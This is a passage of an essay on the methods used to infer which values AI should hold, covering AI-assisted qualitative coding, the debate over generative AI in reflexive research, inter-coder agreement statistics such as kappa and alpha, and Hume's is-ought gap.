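The pilot also found a gap between what people said and what they did, the kind Jerolmack and Khan warn about. About 65% of participants said AI's main role in their work was helping them with tasks rather than doing the tasks for them. In Anthropic's separate data on actual conversations, only 47% of tasks fit that description. The two groups weren't the same, and a user may rework a draft after closing the chat, so participants may have described their own use accurately.

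### One hope and several worries

In the main study, Claude sorted each person's hopes into a single main category but could assign the same person any number of worries. The most common hope was "professional excellence", at 18.8%, and the most common worry was unreliability, at 26.7%. The percentages for hopes had to add up to 100%, while those for worries could add up to about 230% because the average respondent had 2.3 worries. The figures therefore don't show that more people fear an unreliable AI than hope for anything in particular.

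Anthropic also counted how many people discussed certain benefits anywhere in the interview. These categories don't exactly match those for the main hopes, but the two sets of figures differ greatly.

| Main hope | Share | Similar benefit, mentioned anywhere | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Time-saving | 50% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Economic empowerment | 28% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Learning | 33% |

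A developer who saw only the second column might conclude that only a minority of people care about learning. The percentages for worries changed less when Claude counted them across the whole interview, because the original coding already allowed several worries per person. The share of people worried about unreliability rose from 26.7% to 37%, and the share who feared losing the ability to think for themselves rose from 16.3% to 17%.

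Most of the hopes are about what AI could do for people and give little evidence about which values it should have. The worries give more. Claude coded 11.7% of respondents as worried that AI was too restricted and 10.8% as worried that it was too agreeable. One person complained that AI was becoming too timid, and another that Claude had reinforced a false view of their family's problems. A developer could satisfy both by making a chatbot franker. But if the first person mainly wants fewer refusals and the second wants the chatbot to challenge users more, the near-equal percentages don't help the developer choose between them.

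All the respondents used Claude and were willing to be interviewed by it, and the interviewer asked about hopes before worries. Anthropic acknowledges that both facts may have made the answers more positive. Respondents were also discussing AI with a company's AI product, and some addressed Claude directly as "you".

A month later, Anthropic used the same interviews to study the economy, with labels that were further removed from the interview questions. For *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude inferred people's occupations, how secure their jobs were and how much more productive they had become, although the interviewer hadn't asked directly about many of these things. The researchers warn that such inferences could be wrong. Claude rated productivity on a scale that people had designed, where 1 meant "less productive", 2 meant no change and 3 to 7 meant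 gains. The average was 5.1. Because the scale had only one point for losses, someone whose work had become much slower would have received the same rating as someone who had lost ten minutes a week.

### The open letter

In December 2025, the journal *Qualitative Inquiry* published *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a letter supported by 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries. Its lead authors included Braun and Clarke, who had developed reflexive thematic analysis.

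*Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, an approving blog post by Glessmer (2026), lists Jowsey et al.'s three objections to using generative AI in qualitative research: it can't make meaning, qualitative research needs to be done by humans, and the technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter out its toxic content. The third objection is ethical and would apply equally if AI coded perfectly.

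The second ground is partly a matter of definition. If reflexive analysis means that a person examines and uses their own outlook, a language model can't do it, however good its analysis is. A researcher may still find that analysis useful. Most lists of AI values come from counting labels, which isn't reflexive analysis even when people do it.

The letter also makes broader claims, however. De Paoli (2025) points out in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* that the letter says qualitative research as a whole "should remain a distinctly human practice". De Paoli thinks the signatories have confused the question of what machines are with the question of what they can produce. He follows Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of how they behave. De Paoli asks whether a person and a model working together can produce an analysis close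 enough to a human analyst's.

Comparing an AI's results with a human analyst's is a reasonable test when both use a codebook, because there is an agreed way to apply the codes. The test is harder to use for reflexive analysis, because two good analysts may come up with different themes. De Paoli accepts this and says that nobody should expect an exact match. But he leaves it unclear how different an AI's themes would have to be for him to count the attempt as a failure.

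Teixeira and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods* that the risks of using these models outweigh the benefits. One of their objections, which De Paoli quotes, is that researchers can't see how the models arrive at their output. De Paoli replies that people trust many things they don't understand, such as aeroplanes. But when an aeroplane fails, everyone knows about it and investigators find out why, whereas a wrongly coded interview is counted in a percentage, where the error can go unnoticed.

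Other critics of the letter seek a middle position. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of the signatories' concerns, including those about bias and the environment, but doesn't think they justify rejecting every use. She wants to distinguish AI-led analysis from human-led analysis. By that standard, people led the analysis in the PRISM study, whereas in *Values in the Wild* Claude did most of the interpreting and people cleaned up the results afterwards.

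Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, object that generative AI isn't one method. Many models are open, and researchers can configure them for their own purposes. This helps with the worry about opacity, since another team can run the same open model on the same texts, even if neither team understands how it works. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, add that rejecting generative AI completely could cut qualitative researchers off from developments elsewhere. Goh (2026) is less conciliatory in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*. He may be right about some of the signatories' motives, but their objections could still be correct.

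Users of AI coders could borrow a practice from reflexive researchers and include a statement of the coder's outlook, like the one in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study. A model's description of its own outlook isn't reliable, but its developer often publishes what it was trained to value. Readers of *Values in the Wild* who know that Claude was trained to be helpful can be especially careful with "helpfulness".

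### Two attempts at the same interviews

Jowsey and other colleagues had also tested an AI coder, in a paper with "Frankenstein" in the title. According to De Paoli, they gave Microsoft's chatbot Copilot five public datasets and compared its thematic analyses with the original researchers'. One dataset consisted of interviews and group discussions about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, conducted with 12 parents and 21 professionals who worked with such parents.

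Copilot's analysis was very poor. It produced eight themes, all about the parents, and left out the professionals. Of the eight quotations it supplied, seven were made up and one was altered. It also tended to take its material from the first two or three pages.

De Paoli blames the design of the test, in which the researchers gave Copilot all the material at once, with one long prompt that covered every phase of the analysis. He repeated the analysis of the parenting data with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which coded one interview at a time, merged duplicate codes, and only then looked for themes.

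This worked much better. GPT-4o found eight themes for the parents and six for the professionals, and several resembled the published ones. De Paoli looked up 21 of its 273 quotations and found all 21 in the data. If he picked them at random, GPT-4o could still have made up as many as 13% of its quotations without his noticing. He had also changed both the model and the procedure, so he can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the procedure.

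Four of the 21 quotations had words missing. In one, a professional says that there is never any childcare during group therapy and, after some hesitation, calls it a basic thing "we need to be able to provide". GPT-4o joined the two parts without marking the gap, so the professional seems to say that there is never any childcare "we need to be able to provide". De Paoli compares this to the way researchers tighten quotations, though a researcher would normally mark the cut with an ellipsis.

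Other slips appear in De Paoli's results, which list 16 sub-themes, one of them under two different themes, although he asked for 14. Newer models have replaced both systems and may well count better. The themes are more revealing than these slips because they show what kind of meaning the model looked for.

| Theme in the original study | Nearest theme from GPT-4o, according to De Paoli |
|---|---|
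| Coping strategy: façade | Coping mechanisms and strategies |
| Accessible, not just available | Support systems and community |
| Lack of insight | Professional support challenges |
| Connection through shared understanding | None |

The themes on the right are mostly topics, or domain summaries in Braun and Clarke's terms. "Façade" suggests what some parents were doing, presumably hiding how bad things were, while "coping mechanisms and strategies" could apply to any study of stress. "Accessible, not just available" makes a point about services that exist but that people can't use. GPT-4o's labels lose this latent meaning, which is implied rather than stated. The original researchers also had some plain topics, such as "support for children", and the model's descriptions are more informative than its labels. De Paoli himself doesn't think the model did a better job than the researchers.

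If AI coders generally work like this, they will be better at some parts of research on AI values than others. A model could probably find the PRISM respondents who asked for facts, and count them faster than a person could. It might not notice a theme like "let me decide", which appears in answers under three different codes.

### Why three models may be no better than one

A researcher who distrusts a single AI coder may use three from different companies and keep only the labels they all agree on. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

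Suppose three models each decide whether each answer in a survey asks for honesty, and each model gets 10% of the answers wrong. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.1% of the answers, and a majority will be wrong on 2.8%. If the models always make the same mistakes, they will agree on every answer and the majority will still be wrong on 10%.

High agreement among models can mean that they code accurately or that they make the same mistakes. Suppose three models all assign the same code to 97% of the answers. If their mistakes were independent, each model would have an error rate of only about 1%. But they could agree just as often if they all misread a fifth of the answers in the same way.

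Different models are likely to make the same mistakes because their training is similar. Developers train them on much of the same internet text and then adjust them with similar methods, often towards similar ideas of a good assistant. Some developers also train models on other models' output. If three models have all learned to associate a chatbot's apology with honesty, all three will code the apology to the tenant as "honesty".

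Human coders share mistakes too, especially when they have had the same training. But a researcher can usually find someone with a different background to code a sample without seeing the models' labels, and then examine the items on which that person and the models disagree. The software tester who sorted the six invented reports, for example, would have learned more from an hour with the benefits adviser than from a second software tester.

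## What agreement between coders measures

Comparing a second coder's labels with the first's can expose the first coder's mistakes. Researchers usually compare labels on a sample of the texts and report inter-rater agreement, a measure of how often coders working separately give the same passage the same code. Researchers can calculate it in several ways, which sometimes give very different results for the same two coders.

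### One pair of coders, four scores

Suppose the software tester and the benefits adviser now share a codebook. They read 100 chatbot replies and mark each one that shows loyalty to the user. Both mark 2 replies and both leave 90 unmarked. They disagree on the other 8, with each coder marking 4 that the other doesn't. Then they code the same replies for helpfulness, which is much more common. This time both mark 46, both leave 46 unmarked, and they again disagree on 8, split the same way.

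The simplest score is percent agreement, the share of passages on which the coders agree:

*p*ₒ = agreements / passages

Percent agreement is 92% (92/100) for both codes. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) reports a general consensus that percent agreement isn't enough by itself, because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time.

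Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if each coder had used each label as often as they did, but on replies chosen at random. The tester and the adviser each marked 6 of the 100 replies for loyalty. By chance alone, they would both say yes to 0.06 × 0.06 of the replies and both say no to 0.94 × 0.94 of them, a total of 88.7%. Their actual agreement of 92% is only slightly higher, so kappa is 0.29. For helpfulness, each marked half the replies, so chance agreement is 50% and the same 92% agreement gives a kappa of 0.84.

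Krippendorff's alpha starts from the disagreements instead:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed share of disagreements, here 0.08. *D*ₑ is the share expected from pooling both coders' labels and pairing them at random. With two coders, a yes-or-no code and no missing labels, *D*ₑ = 2*n*₁*n*₀ / *n*(*n* − 1), where *n*₁ is the number of yes labels, *n*₀ the number of no labels and *n* the total. For loyalty, that is 2 × 12 × 188 / (200 × 199), or about 0.113, so alpha is 0.29. Alpha hardly differs from kappa in this simple case, but it also works with more than two coders and with missing labels.

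The last of the four is prevalence-adjusted kappa, usually called PABAK. It sets chance agreement at 50%, as if both coders had used yes and no equally often:

PABAK = 2*p*ₒ − 1

| | Loyalty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark it | 2 | 46 |
| Only the tester marks it | 4 | 4 |
| Only the adviser marks it | 4 | 4 |
| Neither marks it | 90 | 46 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
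| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 |

### Why rare codes score badly

Two coders can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa when the code is rare. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, or the kappa paradox, and Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti made it well known in 1990. Xie (2013) counts more than three decades of objections to kappa and is puzzled that the measure is still so popular.

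The low score for loyalty is fair, though. Of the ten replies in which the tester or the adviser found loyalty, both found it in only two. Most of the 92% agreement comes from replies in which nobody would have looked for loyalty, such as a recipe for lentil soup. The eight disagreements matter for judging whether the two coders mean the same thing by "loyalty", and a kappa of 0.29 reflects them better than 92% does.

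PABAK avoids the paradox but can be high even when one coder is useless. Suppose a third coder marks none of the 100 replies, without reading them. The tester marked only 6, so the two agree on 94 and their PABAK is 0.88, which is higher than the tester's score with the adviser, who read every reply. Kappa for the tester and the third coder is 0, as it always is when one coder uses a label and the other never does.

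Kappa for a rare code is also unstable. If the adviser changed her mind and marked one reply that only the tester had marked, kappa for loyalty would rise from 0.29 to 0.42. The same change for helpfulness would raise it from 0.84 to 0.86.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second paradox, in which kappa rises when the coders differ in how often they use a code. Suppose the tester alone had marked all eight disputed replies for loyalty. The tester would then have marked ten replies and the adviser two, and kappa would be 0.31 instead of 0.29, although they would still disagree on eight replies. Alpha would stay the same, because it pools both coders' labels.

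The University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* suggests choosing test cases so that positive and negative ones are balanced. For loyalty, the researchers would first have to find fifty loyal replies, which means doing much of the coding before testing the coders. The resulting kappa would also describe a collection in which loyalty is common, unlike the one they want to code. It seems simpler to publish the four counts. Readers could then calculate any of the scores and see that only ten replies were in question.

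### "Substantial" agreement

Researchers often translate kappa into words with a scale from 1977. Its creators, Landis and Koch, called a kappa of up to 0.2 slight, up to 0.4 fair, up to 0.6 moderate, up to 0.8 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. According to McDonald and colleagues, researchers had cited the scale about 46,000 times by 2019, even though Landis and Koch had called its divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them only as useful benchmarks.

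Klaus Krippendorff is stricter than Landis and Koch. He says it is customary to require an alpha of at least 0.800, and he would accept tentative conclusions down to 0.667. By his standard, much of the agreement that Landis and Koch call substantial supports tentative conclusions at best.

Neither scale adjusts for how the labels will be used. A company that wants to find conversations worth a second look can accept a kappa of 0.5, since a person will read them anyway. If the company wants to announce that its new model is 3% more honest than the old one, 0.5 is probably far too low, because the coders' disagreements could easily be larger than the improvement.

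Measured agreement also depends on the choice of coefficient. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, calculated 20 coefficients for each of four datasets and got very different values from the same data. A researcher who tries several and picks the highest can therefore report a higher category of agreement without changing any of the coding.

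### Fifteen questions about 94 papers

Smart and colleagues, who found that 79% of papers on aligning AI with human values neither define nor describe "values", also published unusually detailed agreement scores. Two of the five annotators read each of the 94 papers and answered a list of questions about it. They discussed only some of their disagreements. In the text, the researchers describe agreement as high, at around 85% on average, but the 15 rows of their table average about 70%, and only three reach 85%. The researchers may have calculated the higher figure after the discussions, but they don't explain the difference.

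These are some of the rows:

| Question | Agreement | Mean kappa | PABAK | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are values measurable? | 88.8% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Which humans' values? | 86.8% | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Does the paper define value? | 75.1% | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Should AI follow human values? | 56.9% | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Are values static or dynamic? | 51.0% | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

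The second row looks like an example of the prevalence paradox. Since 91% of the papers don't refer to any specific group of people, the annotators mostly agreed that no group was mentioned. Their agreement was either good or no better than chance, depending on the column.

The PABAK column uses the formula 2*p*ₒ − 1, which assumes two possible answers, but the annotators could also choose "not applicable". With *k* possible answers, the formula becomes (*kp*ₒ − 1) / (*k* − 1). Using three answers would raise the score for defining value from 0.50 to 0.63.

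The finding that most of these papers don't define "values" holds despite a kappa of 0.22, though the exact figure of 79% doesn't mean much. Suppose that the 79% is an average over the two annotators' answers, and that nearly all of those answers were yes or no. Then both annotators found no definition in about 66.5% of the papers, both found one in about 8.5%, and they disagreed about the other 25%. These shares imply a kappa of 0.25, close to the reported one, so the assumptions are probably not far off. The share of papers without a definition is then about 91% if a definition counts only when both annotators found it, and about 67% if one annotator is enough.

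Other findings are weaker. The researchers report that 53% of the papers treat values as static, but the annotators agreed on this question for only 51% of papers. Agreement, measured by alpha, was lowest on whether a paper takes the position that AI should follow human values. Perhaps few papers say so openly, and the annotators had to infer it from the tone. Even so, this disagreement among trained readers is a problem for anyone who wants to use the literature to decide what AI should value, because they first have to find the papers' normative claims.

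Smart and colleagues caution that their agreement scores are based on the assumption that annotators are interchangeable, and they say that they, as the annotators, are not.

### What an average leaves out

Most studies use many codes and report one agreement score. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale calculated kappa for each value in their codebook and took a weighted average. Two people coded the same tenth of the survey answers, and their average was 0.49. The first coder's agreement with a language model was 0.55 on that sample and 0.51 on all 1,500 answers.

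The model's higher agreement with the first coder is not enough to conclude that it coded better than the second person. The first coder had seen the model's labels before her full round of coding, and she says they made her more alert to answers asking for an obedient AI. The second coder worked without seeing them, so the 0.49 agreement between the two people is the less biased figure. The model also applied codes more freely than the first coder did. Still, the model and the first coder shared nine of their ten most common values, so either would have given a developer much the same rough ranking.

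We can't infer much about the coders' agreement on any single value from the average of 0.49. Only 41 of the 1,500 answers mentioned privacy, and only a tenth of the answers were coded by both people. That tenth would have included about four answers that mentioned privacy, so the measure of agreement on privacy depends on those four.

In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) published separate agreement scores for each code, which shows how much an average can leave out. They asked 29 students to make collages on subjects such as Jesus or World War II, using four image-generation interfaces. One interface offered competing interpretations of the subject, drawn from Wikipedia. For instance, a participant who asked for the signing of the Declaration of Independence learned that Haiti also had a declaration of independence.

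Two of the researchers then coded the interviews. One set of codes recorded the values participants appealed to when they added an image, and another recorded how far the image had changed their original intention.

| Value code | Kappa | Intention code | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 0.83 | Challenge | 1.00 |
| Realism | 0.66 | Expansion | 0.65 |
| Diversity | 0.60 | Direct | 0.64 |
| Aesthetics | 0.38 | Reminder | 0.00 |

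The study's overall score of 0.67 is a weighted average of the value codes only. It would count as substantial on the 1977 scale, even though one of the four values scored 0.38. The perfect score for "challenge" comes from a single instance, which both coders noticed. "Reminder" had three instances, and its kappa would be exactly zero if one coder had found all three and the other none. The researchers calculated all these scores from three interviews, and revised the codes and coded again where needed to resolve disagreements.

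They also wanted to know which interface made people reflect most, and part of their evidence comes from the intention codes, which the 0.67 leaves out. To address this, Shaw and colleagues reviewed together every image for which either of them had recorded a change of intention. This could remove changes that one coder had wrongly seen but, as they point out, it couldn't recover changes that both had missed.

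### Whether to measure agreement at all

Some qualitative researchers think that agreement scores do more harm than good. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* (Halpin, 2024) names Janice Morse, a nursing researcher, among them. Morse attacked the practice in a 1997 editorial, "Perfectly healthy, but dead", whose subtitle calls inter-rater reliability a myth. Her objection is strongest for unstructured interviews. These change as the researcher learns what to ask, so codes that suited the early interviews may not suit the later ones, and a second coder who wasn't in the room knows less than the interviewer.

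Morse, Barrett and colleagues (2002) argue in *Verification Strategies for Establishing Reliability and Validity in Qualitative Research* that researchers should build checks for rigour into a study while they can still correct it, rather than leave them to outside reviewers. A kappa calculated at the end of a project is too late to improve the interviews.

Braun and Clarke object for a different reason. An agreement score counts differences of outlook as error, but in reflexive analysis the analyst is meant to contribute an outlook. Working separately, the tester and the adviser sorted six reports in two quite different ways. If the adviser learns the tester's codebook and applies it just as the tester would, their kappa will be excellent, but their results will no longer include anything about people who can't switch the system off.

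O'Connor and Joffe (2020), however, argue in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* that agreement checks make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. If separate people reach the same interpretation, its basic structure is meaningful to someone other than its author, and a reader who coded the same material would probably reach it too.

Lakens (2026) writes in *On the reliability and reproducibility of qualitative research* that researchers who reject the idea of reliability can easily tell whatever story they like. Lakens, who works in psychology and statistics, noticed that his group always had two people code scientific papers but had never thought of doing the same with interviews. He changed his mind after reading a study by Makel and colleagues, in which two teams analysed the same survey answers about questionable research practices and found largely the same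 themes. However, Makel and colleagues specify that the teams had "similar positionality", meaning roughly that they came to the data from similar backgrounds, which the tester and the adviser did not.

In *The Place of Interrater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (Armstrong et al., 1997), six researchers independently analysed the transcript of one group discussion. They agreed closely on the basic themes but, in the phrase that Lakens quotes, each "packaged the themes differently". Armstrong and colleagues took this to show that qualitative analysis is subjective. Lakens thinks the agreement on themes is the important result and that better instructions would have reduced the differences in packaging. Those differences matter quite a lot for a list of AI values, because the published list contains the themes as the researchers packaged them.

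In the sociology study *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* (Campbell et al., 2013), coders with a detailed codebook agreed only 54% of the time on average, but 96% after discussing their differences. The coders first disagreed partly because they had to decide where each relevant passage began and ended, and two people who mark different stretches of text can't agree on the code for it.

The 54% gives some idea of how often a stranger with the same codebook would agree. The 96% shows that coders who talk to each other can settle most of their differences, perhaps because one had overlooked a sentence or deferred to a supervisor. Some papers, including the one that built a scale from 1,126 incidents, report only that the researchers "resolved disagreements through discussion", which leaves out the more useful figure, agreement before discussion.

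McDonald and colleagues offer a sensible way to settle much of this dispute. They reviewed papers from two computing conferences and found that only about one in nine of the qualitative papers reported a formal agreement score. They don't think all the others should have reported one. In grounded theory, for example, codes are a step towards a theory, and the founding texts don't require a score. A lone ethnographer who spent years with a community may have no colleague who could code the notes. Scores are also unnecessary when the coding needs hardly any interpretation. But the case for measuring agreement is strong when several people divide up the texts, when the codes were fixed in advance, or above all when the findings depend on how often a code appears.

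By that test, most lists of AI values need an agreement score, because their main results are percentages that readers compare across values. Morse's concern about coders who weren't present when the data was collected hardly applies either, because nobody on the research team was present when people wrote their survey answers or chatted with an AI. Researchers can choose to interpret the data freely, but then they shouldn't report percentages.

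### Same rule, right rule, right value

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it gives correct ones. Agreement scores are evidence of reliability, but people easily take them as evidence of more than that. To support a list of AI values, researchers need to establish that coders apply each rule the same way, that the rule identifies the value it is named after, and that AI should hold that value.

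Coders can apply a rule perfectly and agree on every conversation even if the rule doesn't measure honesty. Suppose the codebook tells them to mark a conversation "honesty" whenever the chatbot admits a mistake. The tester and the adviser would both mark the conversation about the tenant's deposit, because the chatbot apologised, and they could code a thousand conversations this way with a kappa of 1. But a chatbot that gave the right answer the first time would get no mark, because it had no mistake to admit, while one that made up a law in every conversation and always apologised would get the highest score for honesty.

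A better codebook could fix that by having coders check whether the chatbot's claims were true and whether it had grounds for its confidence. The work would be slower, and kappa would probably fall, because coders would have to judge what counts as good grounds. So a less reliable rule may well be more valid, and a researcher who revises a codebook only to raise kappa may end up with one that only counts apologies.

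Coders can consistently apply the rule that "obedience" means the chatbot does what the user asks without objecting, and the rule is a fair description of obedience. In the PRISM answers, 82 people asked for obedience. If a landlord asks for a letter falsely telling a tenant that the law allows the landlord to keep the deposit, an obedient chatbot writes it, and both coders correctly mark the chatbot as obedient. Their agreement doesn't help decide whether the chatbot should have written the letter, and neither would a third coder or a clearer definition of obedience. Coders could agree just as well about "dominance" or "amorality", which researchers also found when they coded Claude's conversations, but that agreement wouldn't be a reason to want more of either.

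### When disagreement is informative

Low agreement between coders sometimes shows that people use the same word for different things. It doesn't show that a value is unimportant or that AI shouldn't hold it.

A woman whose first novel went to the printer yesterday asks a chatbot what it thinks of the book. It praises the opening and doesn't mention the dull middle chapters. The adviser marks the reply "kind" because the woman can no longer change anything. The tester marks it "unkind" because the woman will now learn about the middle chapters from a review. They disagree in the same way about dozens of similar replies, so their kappa for kindness is very low.

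To find out what sort of disagreement this is, the researcher can ask the tester and the adviser to code the same replies again a month later. If the tester now calls half of the replies kind, the trouble was carelessness or fatigue. If both give the same answers as before, the researcher can ask each to write down a rule and then apply the other's. If each can reproduce the other's labels, they understand each other, and the low kappa reflects a real dispute about what kindness requires.

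Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found something like this among their own coders. They attributed the disagreement to "divergent but stable interpretations" of certain codes, especially the one for customisation and the one that combines helpfulness, friendship and love. They suggest that coders should develop the codebook together and discuss it more, which would surely raise the score. Lakens cites similar advice from MacQueen and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who regarded disagreement between coders as a sign of ambiguous codes.

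Disagreement between coders often comes from an ambiguity in the codebook, and then the codebook should change. But when a team removes an ambiguity by choosing one meaning, it also decides which answers count toward a code. If it rules that asking for a "friendly" AI isn't asking for a friend, the percentage for friendship falls, and a reader of the final table won't know that two careful people understood the word differently. McDonald and colleagues recommend that researchers consider describing the data that caused the disagreement as well as how they dealt with it. In a study of values, those passages may be among the most useful things to publish.

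High agreement between coders can also hide disagreement between respondents. Two coders could agree on all 729 answers coded as "truthful", since most contain a word like "facts" or "accurate". Their kappa would measure whether they recognise a request for truth, but the respondents would still disagree about the herbal remedy for migraine.

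## Whether recorded harms show which values AI should hold

Suppose that coding had none of these problems. Two coders read a thousand incident reports and agree on every label, and each code picks out just what its name suggests. They find that chatbots often state falsehoods as fact and that people suffer for it, and they conclude that AI should be honest. Few readers would object to the conclusion, so it's easy to overlook how many steps lead to it:

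1. People reported events of kind K as harms.
2. K recurs across the data.
3. Developers ought to prevent whatever recurs as a reported harm.
4. To prevent K, an AI has to hold value V.
5. So AI should hold V.

Here K stands for stating falsehoods as fact, and V stands for honesty. The same steps would lead from leaked data to privacy, or from biased hiring to fairness.

### Testing the premises

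Premise 1 is safe if it is limited to the claim that people reported these events. Premise 2 depends on how broadly the coder defines K, because almost anything recurs if the category is broad enough. The tenant's invented law and the Brazilian judge's legal errors are two cases of "false statements given as fact", but only one case each of "bad advice to tenants" and "errors in a judgment".

Premise 3 is false as it stands, because a complaint without merit doesn't gain any by recurring. When a bank's fraud program works well, card thieves keep losing money they had counted on. If they all filed complaints, their losses would recur in the data, but the bank should still run the program. A more realistic example is the iFlytek article that called Mao Zedong "narrow-minded", which coders recorded as a harm. A government that disliked such articles could report hundreds of them. Recurrence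 is still useful to engineers, because it suggests that something in the system keeps producing the same result.

Premise 4 is too strong. A developer could stop a chatbot from inventing laws by checking every citation against a legal database and deleting any that aren't in it. The chatbot wouldn't have to value honesty. A model that did value honesty may well avoid other falsehoods that the filter's designers didn't think of, but that depends on how models generalise from their training, which incident reports do little to test.

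If premise 3 means that developers ought to prevent K no matter what else is lost, it follows that they should switch off nearly every AI system, since doing so is the surest way to stop a chatbot from stating falsehoods. If it means just that developers have some reason to prevent K, the conclusion is only that there is some reason for AI to hold V, and other reasons may outweigh it.

### Hume's gap and Prior's tea drinkers

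Premise 3 is the only premise with an "ought" in it, and David Hume's complaint in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) applies to attempts to replace it with more facts. The philosopher complained that writers describe what is and isn't the case, then suddenly start using "ought" in every sentence. He wanted to know how this new relation could be "a deduction from others which are entirely different from it".

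Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, treats this as a point about logic, because you can't get out of a valid argument what you didn't put in. "God commands me to do X" doesn't entail "I ought to do X" without the added premise that I ought to do what God commands. This added premise is a bridge premise, the moral premise needed to get from what is the case to what ought to be. Premise 3 is the bridge premise in the argument from recorded harms, and without it no number of reports would entail anything about what AI should value.

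The logician Arthur Prior, who had once defended Hume's view, attacked it in 1960 with examples like this one:

- Many people in England drink tea.
- Therefore, either many people in England drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The argument is valid, since "A" always entails "A or B". If its conclusion is a moral claim, Prior has derived a moral claim from a fact about tea. If it isn't, it can be combined with a second non-moral premise, that not many people in England drink tea. Together they entail the moral claim that every New Zealander ought to be shot. So Hume's rule seems to fail either way.

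Philosophers have mostly replied by restating the rule more carefully. Pigden points out that Prior could just as validly have concluded that either many people in England drink tea or every New Zealander is a hedgehog. The first argument would stay valid if any other words replaced "ought". Pigden's version of the rule therefore says that moral terms can appear in the conclusion of a valid argument from non-moral premises only if they are replaceable in this way. The second argument is valid only because its premises include the sentence about shooting New Zealanders, so those premises do have moral content. Gerhard Schurz reached a similar result while treating "ought" as a logical word like "or", which Pigden's approach doesn't allow.

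The philosopher Gillian Russell gives the most general reply. Pigden (2025), reviewing her book *Barriers to Entailment* under the same title, explains it using what logicians call ideal worlds, the possible worlds in which everything is as it ought to be. If different worlds counted as ideal, "many people in England drink tea" would stay true, but "every New Zealander ought to be shot" might switch from true to false. Russell proves that premises of the first kind never entail a conclusion of the second kind, unless the premises guarantee that the conclusion stays true whichever worlds are ideal. Prior's first argument falls under this exception. The premises of his second argument, taken together, depend on which worlds are ideal, so they aren't purely descriptive.

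Applying Prior's trick to incident reports would achieve very little. "A chatbot misled a tenant" entails "either a chatbot misled a tenant or AI should be honest". But deriving "AI should be honest" from that would also require showing that no chatbot misled the tenant, which would contradict the report.

Pigden denies that Hume's gap makes moral claims mere opinion, though people sometimes take it that way. Russell proves similar barriers between the past and the future, and between particular cases and general laws, and nobody concludes from this that claims about the future can't be true.

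The comparison also suggests an objection to requiring a bridge premise at all. Past incidents don't entail that chatbots will invent laws next year, but they are good evidence for it. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that facts can likewise support value judgements without entailing them. Alexandrova gives the example of developmental psychologists, who came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what happens to orphans in institutions.

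This is a fair point, so someone who has read 1,126 incident reports may be a better judge of what AI should avoid than someone who has read none. But the psychologists learned from what the orphans' lives were like, and they relied on their existing belief that some ways of growing up are worse than others. They wouldn't have learned the same thing from a count of the case files coded "attachment".

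### Whether "harm" is already a moral word

A defender of coded lists can also argue that the data are already moral, so no bridge from "is" to "ought" is needed. "Harm" looks like a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Standard examples are "cruel", "generous" and "rude", in contrast to thin words such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate a thing but describe little of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Bernard Williams, who introduced the label, held that such concepts are both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether an act is cruel depends on what happened, and its cruelty often gives people a reason not to do it. Hilary Putnam and other philosophers have used thick concepts to challenge any sharp division between facts and values. On this view, anyone who reports that a chatbot harmed a man is already saying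 that something bad happened, so the argument doesn't start from a purely descriptive claim.

Philippa Foot gave an early argument of this kind in 1958. She thought that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. Calling it rude condemns it, so the description alone seems to imply an evaluation.

The usual reply is to make the same argument with a word one dislikes, such as "lewd". Many people agree that a certain dance is an overt sexual display but see nothing wrong with it. By the same argument the dance is presumably "lewd", which also condemns, but these people would accept the word only in a neutral sense, perhaps in scare quotes. An atheist might treat "blasphemous" the same way if a chatbot wrote a joke about a prophet.

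This doesn't quite refute Foot, who could answer that a dried plum is still a prune even if someone refuses to call it one. But whoever is right, a coded list of harms doesn't show which values AI should hold. If "harm" applies to an event only because of what happened, people can accept the word and still ask whether anyone ought to prevent such events. If the word already condemns the event, people can ask whether whoever applied it was right to condemn the event.

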